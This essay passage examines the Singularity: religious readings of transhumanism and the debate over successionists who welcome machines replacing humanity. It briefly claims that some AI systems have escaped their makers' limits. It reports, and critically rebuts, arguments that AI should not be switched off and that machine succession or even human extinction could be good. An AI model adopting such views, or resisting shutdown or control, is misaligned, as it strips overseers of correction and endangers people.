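Nordmann also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption, so people should consider the chance of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann read this as moving from "nobody can be sure it won't happen" to "it is as likely as not". People do often make that mistake, but Bostrom was asking for something more modest, and events since then have supported him. Twenty years later,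 governments and companies are debating policy on machine intelligence.

Another of Nordmann's examples comes from the minutes of a workshop on brain implants. They recorded that patients' rate of communication had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and suggested that it might match natural speech by 2020 if it kept rising at a similar rate. Nordmann mocked the extrapolation and doubted that any trend led to speech-like communication. By 2026 a Neuralink participant could produce 75 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was much too early, as he suspected, but the development he thought too speculative to discuss was well under way.

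Ethical concern also probably should not be limited to what is likely. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is, on average, as bad as eighty million certain deaths. Some preparations take longer than the warning time available, and researchers need guidance before they decide what to build next. Even global warming was speculative at first. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much the planet would warm with extra carbon dioxide, decades before anybody could measure the effect. But with large enough stakes, this reply would justify worrying about almost anything, so a writer still needs to give some evidence for the "if".

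The evidence is stronger for some parts of the trilemma than for others. AI systems already help to build their successors, and some have escaped the limits their makers set, so concern about controlling them is no longer the kind of speculation Nordmann attacked. Uploading a human being is still speculative, with very little evidence behind it. Anyone who says that people must choose today between extinction, transcendence and stasis treats uploading as no less real than the problem of controlling AI, and asks them to choose before anyone has shown that unaltered people could not live alongside such machines.

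## The Singularity compared with religious promises of salvation

Kurzweil expects technology to end death, bring back the dead and fill the universe with mind. Christianity promised eternal life, resurrection and a new creation many centuries earlier, and many scholars of religion doubt that the likeness is a coincidence. They read the Singularity as an eschatology, a teaching about the end of the world and the final destiny of humanity. If they are right, people may believe in transcendence for reasons that have little to do with the thin evidence for uploading.

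These scholars often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The claim that the ideas descend from religion requires a record of who read, heard or believed what. The claim that they resemble religious ideas in structure requires detailed matches that other modern ideas lack. The claim that the Singularity meets the same needs as religion requires evidence about believers, and it does not establish descent. A running club may both provide fellowship and discipline, as a church does, and have no historical connection to the church.

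### Technology and the recovery of Eden

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), a title he meant literally, the historian of technology David Noble argued that modern technological hopes descend from Christian ones. In his account, learned Christians at first ranked manual work far below contemplation. From the ninth century, some began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam lost in Eden. Noble traced this hope through the writings of theologians and inventors, from Carolingian scholars to twentieth-century engineers working on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetics.

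His evidence for the early period is good. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that humanity had lost both its innocence and its dominion over nature in the Fall, and that people could partly repair the first loss by faith and the second by arts and sciences. The founders of the Royal Society took Bacon as their model, so the idea reached people who helped build modern science. The evidence is weaker for AI. Researchers who talked of immortal minds in the 1980s seldom mentioned Adam, and people in societies that had never heard of Adam have also wanted to live forever.

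Noble concluded that technology often fails people because its makers are not trying to meet human needs, a view the philosopher Michael Zimmerman quotes in *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (2008). Noble's conclusion may fit a plan to leave the body behind, but it poorly describes vaccines and washing machines.

Some transhumanists draw directly on religious thinkers. *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (Tirosh-Samuelson, 2012) describes Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian ascetic who thought God had given humanity the task of raising the dead by scientific means and governing the universe. Fedorov inspired several pioneers of Russian spaceflight, and the Russian Transhumanist Association adopted his view in its founding declaration. Julian Huxley published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927 and later wrote the introduction to the English edition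 of *The Phenomenon of Man*. In that book, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described evolution as drawing all minds towards a final unity, the Omega Point.

Much less is known about whether religion influenced Kurzweil, the most prominent of these thinkers. Tirosh-Samuelson notes that he shares Fedorov's hope of universal resurrection but may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology. She adds that rabbinic Judaism also teaches resurrection and that Kurzweil was born Jewish. His parents sent him to a Unitarian church, which introduced him to several religions. Any or none of these may have influenced him. He says he started studying trends in technology to time his inventions.

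In his history of these ideas, *Virtual Immortality* (2021), the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger traces them to more sources, including the Enlightenment's belief in progress, philosophies of evolution, cybernetics and science fiction as well as Christian thought. There is therefore good evidence that religion gave rise to the broad hope that technology can perfect humanity, and that it shaped the ideas of a few particular people. Nobody has shown that it explains the specific idea of copying a mind into a computer.

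### Apocalyptic AI

The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci has made the most detailed case that the Singularity resembles religious promises of salvation. His paper *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a new, heavenly world, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. All three rest on a view of the universe as divided in two. Geraci compared texts such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, a Jewish work of about AD 100, with popular books by Kurzweil and by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. For his book of the same name, he also interviewed AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life.

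Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, gives page references for each match. The table sets out the main ones.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body | Mind against body |
| Alienation | The good suffer, and sin taints everyone | Death is a "wanton loss of knowledge and function" | Biological brains can never think as well as machines |
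| A new world | God's kingdom, free of evil | Robots cross the universe and leave "a subtler world" of thought | "Dumb" matter turns into intelligence |
| Perfected bodies | Glorified bodies like those of angels | Robot bodies, and later simulated ones | Virtual bodies |
| Return of the dead | God raises them | Later minds simulate them | Technology recreates people such as his father |
| Why it must happen | God has planned it | Evolution leads there | The law of accelerating returns leads there |

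Geraci also finds that Moravec's predictions match the order of events in Revelation, where Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and sends down the New Jerusalem. Moravec expects robots to keep people in comfort for a time, much as in Eden, before machine minds replace biological life altogether.

Some of these similarities are more significant than others. Marxists also describe a divided world, an alienated people and a better society that history will bring about, so those features may show only that Moravec and Kurzweil were modern Westerners with large hopes. The return of the dead is harder to explain that way, because a forecast about computers doesn't have to include it. But Moravec and Kurzweil leave out an important feature of Revelation, God's judgment of the wicked, whom he throws into a lake of fire. Their accounts have no wicked people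 to punish, and evolution involves no moral judgment.

An essay published by the Social Science Research Council adds that the AI story, like many religious ones, requires a period of upheaval before the new Eden. This fits de Garis, who expects a war that kills billions, much better than it fits Moravec. Others in Geraci's group depart from the pattern in different ways. The British engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, wants people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. The resemblance is strongest in the books of two men, but they have the most readers.

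Geraci uses Japan to argue that a society's religion affects how it receives robots. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests blessed some of the first industrial robots when factories installed them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a Buddha, though he denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci says Japanese engineers have felt less need to escape the body. The contrast with the United States is suggestive, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including their supply of workers and the robots in their comics, so comparing them can't separate the causes.

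Geraci also tried to find out how far these beliefs had spread. In a survey advertised on a hobby website, 30% of the robot enthusiasts who volunteered to answer had read at least one book of the kind he describes, though this doesn't show that they believed what they read. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. An engineering magazine published a special report on the Singularity in 2008, but most of its contributors thought it was far away or impossible. Syed Mustafa Ali's *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* objects that Geraci's reading of religion leaves out race, a criticism that belongs with the political ones in the next section.

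In his later book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, excerpted by ThePrint, Geraci says that most films people call apocalyptic are only eschatological, because the world ends and nothing better begins. An apocalypse in the Jewish and Christian sense ends one world in order to start a better one. By that test, transcendence is apocalyptic, extinction caused by a paperclip-making AI is only eschatological, and stasis is neither, since history carries on. So even if resembling a promise of salvation were a strong reason to doubt a forecast, it would be a reason to doubt only transcendence.

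### Kurzweil's universe and the idea of theosis

Zimmerman concentrates on theosis, the Christian teaching that people can come to share in God's life and become like God. It is central to Eastern Orthodoxy, and Zimmerman also finds it in Martin Luther, who wrote in 1515 that God becomes man "in order that man should become God". Zimmerman argues that believers in the Singularity draw, knowingly or not, on the German philosopher Hegel's revised version of this teaching.

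Paul and Luther taught that people can pray and repent, but only God can save them. Hegel made God depend on human history. In his philosophy, *Geist* (spirit or mind) first exists as nature, which isn't aware of itself, and becomes fully conscious only when human beings understand the world and recognise their own freedom. Kurzweil also describes a universe that becomes conscious through its creatures, but he expects posthumans to complete the process.

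He divides this history into six epochs, which Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, summarises from Kurzweil's 2024 book:

1. Physics and chemistry produce atoms and molecules.
2. Life stores information in DNA.
3. Animals store it in brains.
4. People store it in technology.
5. Human and digital intelligence merge.
6. Intelligence spreads through the universe and turns all matter into a computer.

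Kurzweil believes the fifth epoch is about to begin. In 2005 he wrote that in the final epoch the universe will "wake up", which he described as "about as close to God as I can imagine". He also concluded that humans are central to the universe after all, because their brains and thumbs made technology possible.

The first four epochs are a reasonable, if selective, summary of the past, but the sixth is a prediction. Zimmerman notes that Kurzweil makes the transformation of the entire universe conditional on faster-than-light travel, which is impossible under known physics. Without it, the expansion of space puts roughly 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe permanently out of reach. The biologist Stanley Salthe thinks life and mind exist because they help the universe run down, so he expects it to end in equilibrium rather than as a universal mind. The second law of thermodynamics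 allows intelligence to keep spreading for a very long time, but it seems to rule out this continuing forever.

Zimmerman shows that Kurzweil's story resembles Hegel's, but not that Kurzweil got it from Hegel, and the phrase "knowingly or not" makes the claim of descent hard to test. Zimmerman's moral worry doesn't depend on that claim. Hegel wrote that a great historical figure must "trample down many an innocent flower." Believers have committed terrible acts when sure they were carrying out God's will, so Zimmerman asks what people might feel entitled to do if they believed the universe needed them to produce its next stage. Nothing in Kurzweil's writing recommends such acts, but a cosmic purpose makes the survival of one species seem minor.

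### Whether the Singularity does the work of a religion

Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, calls transhumanism a "secularist faith" because it puts religious hopes into secular language and gives technology the power to save. She bases this on the writings of transhumanists and the scholars who study them. Like religions, she argues, the movement has leaders, authoritative texts, a moral vision, a story that gives history a direction, and a wish for new members. She finds the religious themes in the part of the movement that hopes to live forever in computers, but describes the part that wants better medicine and sharper minds now as plainly secular.

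Tirosh-Samuelson admits that whether transhumanism is a religion depends on how one defines religion. Geraci borrows a definition from the historian David Chidester, who describes religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but a secular philosophical discussion of animal rights might fit it too. Transhumanism does not qualify if a religion needs gods, prayer and ritual, and Tirosh-Samuelson says only that it will eventually develop rituals. In 2012 she estimated that the movement had about 5,000 people. A small group can still be a religion, but most people who now talk about superintelligence have never joined any such movement.

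Mareš makes the claim about needs most directly, calling the Singularity a myth that can give people meaning, hope and an answer to the question of what comes after death. He finds four parts in it: a prophecy, a crisis of identity, an in-between stage in which people are no longer what they were, and a moment of salvation. But he analyzes only the story, which can't show how it affects the people who hear it. Mareš also says that the Singularity's importance as a myth doesn't depend on whether it will occur, but no question matters more to anyone deciding what to do about the trilemma.

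The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, has studied millennialism, the expectation of a coming perfect age. Christians disagree about how it will arrive. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until Christ returns to put it right, so they think human effort can do little to bring the new age about. Postmillennialists expect people to build the good society before he returns. Writers on the Singularity disagree in a similar way, since some wait for a sudden event and others for the slow results of research and politics. Hughes thinks such hopes can move people to useful action but can also distort their judgement, for example by making them passive or too ready to see everything in terms of salvation and doom. Transhumanists can use his comparison to check their own thinking for these mistakes.

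Evidence about believers comes mainly from anthropologists. Abou Farman did fieldwork among Americans who hope to defeat death, including supporters of cryonics, which freezes the dead in case later doctors can revive them. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he sees the wish for technical immortality as a product of secular societies, which took away the afterlife and taught people to treat bodies as things that science can repair. He resists the idea that it is a religion in disguise. People can thus share a need with religious believers without having inherited the religious way of meeting it.

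Beth Singler has studied transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligence, online and in person. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, report her argument that anxiety underlies both hopeful and fearful visions of AI. This would explain why the same people can move quickly between expecting paradise and expecting extinction. Singler has also collected posts by people who said they were "blessed by the algorithm" when a website promoted their work. Many of them were joking or half-joking, so religious phrases do not always express religious belief.

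Fieldwork of this kind shows that some people get comfort and purpose from believing in the Singularity. It can't show how common this is, because anthropologists spend time with committed believers. It also doesn't explain why someone who doesn't want to be immortal might worry about losing control of AI.

### What a religious origin says about a forecast

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci suggests that the parallel with religion makes Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts look less likely. No apocalyptic vision has come true yet, so it is fair to ask why theirs should. He also gives the obvious reply that both men can point to real technical achievements.

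The reply is stronger than the argument, because a belief's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis, but in 1965 astronomers reported the radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind. Zimmerman himself quotes a scientist who in 2007 called reprogrammed skin cells "the Holy Grail" and compared the work to turning lead into gold. The cells were real despite the religious and alchemical language, and Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for them in 2012.

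Failed prophecies are also a poor guide to Kurzweil's chances of being right because the prophets used a different method. A date calculated from the Book of Daniel and one calculated from the price of computing may both be wrong, but the failure of the first is little evidence against the second. The historical record also can't include a correct prophecy of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

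A religious motive can make a believer's confidence weaker evidence for a prediction. Suppose a reader gives a prediction a 10% chance and then learns that an expert accepts it. If the expert would accept it in 80% of the cases where it was true and 20% of those where it was false, the reader should raise the chance to about 31%. If the expert wants the prediction to be true so much that he would accept it 80% of the time either way, the reader should leave the chance at 10%. Wishful thinking of this kind makes the expert's opinion uninformative, but it isn't evidence against the prediction, and his arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

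Kurzweil has an obvious motive for believing in the Singularity. He has written a book on how to live long enough to live forever, and he told *Rolling Stone* that he hopes technology can bring back his father. But motives are easy to find on every side, so they don't settle the question. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who supports technological immortality, says that religions feel threatened by it because it competes with what they offer.

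The comparison with prophecy is most useful when it suggests something to check, such as whether forecasters place salvation just within their own lifetimes. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed in the early 1990s that colleagues who expected to upload their minds tended to expect it to happen when they were about seventy. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 published dates for human-level AI and did not find it, but more than a third of forecasters placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. This resembles a prophecy whose date keeps moving, although different people made the predictions. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept his date for human-level AI at 2029 since 1999.

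Another test is how believers respond when a predicted date passes. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, and they went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and scored himself at 86%. Volunteers organised by Armstrong judged fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions for that year to be true. Most people judge their own work generously, so the gap doesn't make his forecasts religious prophecy, but it is a reason to have someone else assess them.

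Some claims about the Singularity cannot be proved wrong. If growth in computing stalls, a believer in accelerating returns can say for decades that the next technology has not arrived yet. The predicted awakening of the universe has no deadline, and no behaviour by an uploaded mind would prove that it was unconscious. But the prediction that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029 can be wrong, and so can a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research. The parts of the trilemma that most resemble religion concern transcendence, and they are mostly the hardest to test. The argument that people could lose control of machines involves no resurrection or new creation, and its merits do not depend on religious prophecy.

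### Transhumanists on the religious reading

Many transhumanists reject the comparison. Bostrom calls transhumanism an extension of secular humanism. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that accepting the Singularity was a matter of understanding, not faith, though the same book refers to the need for a new religion. One transhumanist whom Zimmerman cites replies more broadly to Christian critics who accuse the movement of Gnosticism, an ancient belief that the material world is a botched creation from which secret knowledge can free the soul. He says that such critics are really against modernity, that people have been altering themselves for centuries, and that someone who wants a body that hurts less and lasts longer does not despise bodies. His argument applies well to someone who wants a knee replacement, but less well to Moravec, who expects uploaded minds to give up even their robot bodies.

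Others accept the religious reading and want to take it further. Gregory Jordan argued in 2006 that transhumanists should define their movement as a religion, because it offers direction, awe and something greater than the present. He thought that, unlike older faiths, it would have no dogma. Hughes has urged transhumanists to talk with churches, partly because making enhancement safe and cheap for everyone would need a broad political coalition. He expects every world religion to develop both a transhumanist wing and one that resists transhumanism.

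Bainbridge predicts that technological immortality will put religion "largely out of business" and expects conflict over it. He imagines a mob of fanatics breaking into an archive of uploaded personalities to erase them, a crime he calls infocide. His fear assumes that the files are people, which is still an open question.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association sees no conflict between Mormonism and transhumanism. Mormons believe that God progresses and that humans may eventually become like him, taking the knowledge they gain in this life into the next. The association was the first religious group to affiliate with the World Transhumanist Association, and its president, Lincoln Cannon, has asked whether Mormonism is the most transhumanist religion. Tirosh-Samuelson noted that Mormons count service to others and education among the works required for eternal life, but that transhumanists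 had so far taken little social action, despite their talk of benefiting humanity.

### Why theologians distinguish apotheosis from grace

Christians who believe in theosis also hope to become like God, so their objection to transhumanists is to how they expect to do it. In orthodox teaching, likeness to God is a gift of grace, and the person who receives it remains a creature who depends on God. In the apotheosis Kurzweil describes, creatures give themselves divine powers. The goals also differ, since Kurzweil wants more intelligence, beauty and time, whereas a Christian hopes for communion with someone else, which no amount of processing power can force.

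*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, calls it idolatry to try to replace God with something people have made. It adds that AI may be more tempting than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI at least appears to speak. The note says that people who worship AI are ultimately worshipping humanity and become slaves to their own work.

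The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, addresses transhumanism directly in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It starts from the fact that humans are finite and know it. People may treat their limits as absolute, flee into an imaginary infinity, or come to terms with them. The commission recommends living with the tension, in the hope of a fulfilment that comes as a gift. It judges the transhumanist search for immortality within this world naive and arrogant. It distinguishes this from posthumanism, the view that there is no human form worth preserving, which it calls an escape. The title of its conclusion describes divinisation (theosis) as "true humanisation". Courtney Mares's OSV News report *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (2026) highlights the commission's warning about a counterfeit "virtual God" in a world governed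 by machines.

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. In Genesis, the builders want a tower that reaches heaven, and God stops them by confusing their language. Zimmerman had already discussed this story and observed that science has since given people a common language again. Kurzweil replies to critics who see blasphemy in this that ideas of God should change as human knowledge grows.

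None of these texts says that anti-ageing treatment or uploading would fail, and the commission wants Christians to take up whatever is good in scientific progress. The theological distinction depends on what people expect from a technology rather than which technology they use. A patient who takes antibiotics, for example, isn't trying to save her own soul. On this view, someone who lived for ten thousand years would still lack what salvation offers, because eternal life is more than a very long life. Vinge had a similar worry, that a mind living that long would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, but he hoped to solve the problem by making the mind bigger.

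The distinction between gift and achievement means little to readers who don't believe in God, but the point about slavery to one's own work doesn't depend on theology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised a related concern from inside the industry in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He complained that many public figures in AI, including company leaders, speak of the coming world as if it were their mission to bring it about alone, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, and to put practical technical goals in essentially religious terms.

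"Machines of Loving Grace" takes its title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone. In the essay, Dario Amodei suggests that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten, end most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. He doesn't write like a prophet, but some of his promises resemble those of prophets. They can be tested, since doctors will be able to count how many diseases remain. However, the five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" arrives, so testing the timeline requires someone to decide when that has happened.

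## Those who welcome replacement by machines, and their critics

Some people think the replacement of humanity, a catastrophe in the trilemma, could be the best thing humans ever bring about. They favour succession, in which machines they regard as humanity's heirs replace it. De Garis gave this attitude to a fictional party, the Cosmists, but real people also hold it, including a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

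### The case for succession

Moravec made an early case for replacement by machines in *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit both genes and culture, and he thought that culture had become more important and that genes would lose their purpose once machines could carry human knowledge forward by themselves. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his remark that, after four billion years of competition, our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves". In *Robot* (1999) he called the machines "ourselves in more potent form". He advised people to give them every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

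Moravec compares the machines that would replace humans to our children, which makes succession sound natural because most parents hope their children will outlive them. But a machine could store everything humans know without caring about any of it, as an encyclopedia does. Moravec has to assume that the machines would inherit our values along with our knowledge.

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards, argues more from inevitability. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain power over time. These steps are close to the trilemma's first two premises. Sutton concludes that people should not resist, even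 though the machines may "displace us from existence".

That conclusion doesn't follow from inevitability alone, since doctors treat patients even though everyone eventually dies. Sutton's other argument is about fairness. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. Asked about machines that decided to wipe out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". But parents do restrain a child who is about to hurt someone, and few would accept being killed by one.

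Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer that it decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and experiences. He therefore opposes a careless race, which might produce an unworthy successor, and wants governments to coordinate.

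In June 2025 Faggella gathered about a hundred people for a symposium in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025). Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes another of his symposia, where the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. The British cosmologist Martin Rees gave the idea of replacement some scientific prestige when he argued, in Faggella's podcast episode *Martin Rees*, that people should step aside for machines if the machines are conscious.

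Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began among Twitter users in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in 2023. He borrows the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and disperse more of it. Living things do this well, and industrial civilisations do it better. Verdon concludes that people should speed up growth and intelligence. According to the movement's founding notes, e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life.

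England's theory is contested, but even if it is right, it describes what matter tends to do, not what anyone should want. A forest fire disperses energy very effectively, but that doesn't make it desirable. A reader commenting on the essay *Alignment and succession* agrees that a theory has gone wrong if it values a uniform cloud of gas above everything else, but adds that succession doesn't require maximising anything. Someone could simply prefer a world in which copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had replaced every human. This case for succession doesn't rely on bad physics, but it gives no argument for the preference.

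### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk used to be among the critics. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a party at which Google's co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as the next stage of evolution and called Musk a "speciesist" for worrying about it. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes an August 2014 tweet in which Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. According to The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026), by early 2026 he was stating flatly that humans were the boot loader.

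At the beginning of October 2026 Elon Musk went further, writing that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took him to mean that humanity fulfils its purpose by building an AI that tramples everyone on its way to colonising the universe. Its reporter asked Musk's company xAI whether succession was company policy and got no immediate reply. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted him more mildly, as recasting an old warning while still being concerned about safety.

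The post doesn't mention human survival, so it doesn't settle the matter. A boot loader has no further use once the main system is running, which supports the hostile reading. But Musk may have meant only that, if humans are a boot loader, spreading intelligence through space would be a good result. On 1 December he told *Tablet* magazine that he wanted both humanity and AI to flourish, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that in the same interview he suggested humans might serve as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence.

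These later statements weaken the claim that Musk wants people gone, but don't refute it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls Musk an unreliable narrator, had concluded months earlier in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Musk's response to the risk is clearer than his hopes. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20% and decided to keep building it because he thinks nobody can stop it.

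### Whether species matters

Moravec, Sutton, Faggella, Rees and Verdon disagree about what a successor must have, but none of them thinks it must be human. Rees thinks it must be conscious, while Sutton talks mainly about intelligence. All five reason that people are valuable because of some property that machines could also have, perhaps to a greater degree, so a world of such machines could be at least as good as ours.

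If the property that matters is intelligence, a universe of brilliant machines that feel nothing would count as a success. If it is consciousness, someone has to show that the machines have it. Nobody has a test good enough to justify handing the world over to them, and the machines' own testimony would be no more help than an upload's.

Page's word "speciesist" comes from the debate about animals. Peter Singer, who made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), argued that ignoring a being's suffering because of its species is as arbitrary as ignoring it because of race. That is a good reason to treat conscious machines well, but it doesn't make people replaceable. Smarter machines would have no more right to people's homes or lives than a family of geniuses has to those of a less intelligent family. A person can therefore accept Singer's argument about species and still object to succession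 for the sake of the individuals it would displace.

Others defend loyalty to the species itself. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* appeals to a preference for one's own kind. Its author would not kill or sterilise relatives to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes that part of him still objects to being succeeded by conscious individuals who care about art and philosophy. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to take the Earth. Most people would fight back without first asking whether the aliens had a richer culture. Williams used a similar story in "The Human Prejudice" (2006), in which wise and fair aliens have concluded that the universe would be better without us. He thought the only question left would be which side one was on.

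Loyalty to the human species can't justify everything, since racists also appeal to a preference for their own kind. But people who decline to build successors harm nobody, because machines that never exist can't be deprived of anything. The argument from loyalty is therefore strongest now, while people can still choose whether to build conscious machines. Once such machines exist, loyalty would be a much weaker reason for mistreating them.

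### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once wanted the Singularity as soon as possible. At seventeen, he wrote in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are" and that any later problems were not ours to solve. In 2000 he helped found an organisation to bring about superintelligence. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

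He explained his early reasoning in blog posts in 2008. He had thought that if some things are truly right, a superintelligence would discover and act on them, so it would preserve humans if they deserved to survive. He had also thought that nothing would be lost if nothing was right. Over the following years he decided that this was a mistake because greater intelligence doesn't bring better goals with it, a claim Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. He then spent years trying to work out how to build a machine with good goals. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs.

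In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a mind could share nearly all human values and still produce a worthless future. A mind that lacked only boredom, for example, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He would object to such a successor because of the future it would produce, so his change of mind did not depend on any new attachment to *Homo sapiens*.

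This bears on the successionists' view, as Samuel describes it, that AIs could become our moral superiors and that aligning them with human values would therefore be wrong. People have to use the values they already have to recognise moral superiority, and if those values are too poor for the task, they can't tell a better successor from a worse one. Faggella can reply that people have improved their morals before, for instance by abolishing slavery, after hearing arguments they could follow. That is true, but those people could reconsider afterwards, and succession would leave nobody to do so.

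### Three views of extinction

Torres, whose terms for different kinds of extinction helped distinguish transcendence from death, has also classified views on whether extinction would be bad. The classification relies on the distinction between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On these views, mass killing is terrible, but humanity's end would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children. Torres broadly agrees. Further-loss views add the value of what extinction prevents, such as future happiness, unfinished science, or art that nobody would look at again. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the death of everyone would prevent humanity's whole future.

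Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to continue. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* quotes the philosopher David Benatar's view that it would be better "if there were no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)". Some environmentalists reach a similar conclusion for the sake of nature. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* cites the critic Adam Kirsch on people who think only the collapse of civilisation can restore nature's sovereignty. Nearly all pro-extinctionists reject killing as the means.

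Suppose conscious machines with good lives painlessly replace humanity. The machines might kill everyone in their sleep, or people might freely decide to have no more children and leave the world to the machines. People who hold the further-loss view will judge these cases differently depending on what they value.

| View | Everyone dies asleep | People choose to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because it cuts eight billion lives short | Not bad |
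| Further loss, counting all happiness equally | Could be good overall | Good if the machines are happier |
| Further loss, valuing human life and culture | Even worse than the deaths alone | Bad |
| Pro-extinctionist (Benatar) | Very bad deaths, and the machines can still suffer | Better for humans, but suffering continues |

The argument that killing everyone could be good comes from total utilitarianism, which adds up all the happiness in the world regardless of who has it. If eight billion people each lost 40 years of life, the loss would be 320 billion years. A trillion machines would together live that many years in about four months, so if their lives were good and humans stood in their way, killing the humans would increase total happiness. Many people would take this as a reason to reject total utilitarianism. Someone who cares about total happiness can also believe that people have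 rights which no gain to others can override.

Benatar favours human extinction but has good reason to oppose succession by machines. He thinks the absence of suffering is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. On this view, creating a mind that will suffer at all wrongs it, and creating trillions of them would be worse. Successionists, by contrast, would regard a lifeless universe as a disaster, and they favour human extinction because they value the future of minds so highly.

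On the equivalence view, the childless version also depends on how the last generation lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many people would lose interest in their projects if they knew nobody would come after them. Machines that looked after the old and continued their work might reduce that loss of interest. But Mogensen's remark about Parfit applies here too. Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which is much weaker than saying that they will.

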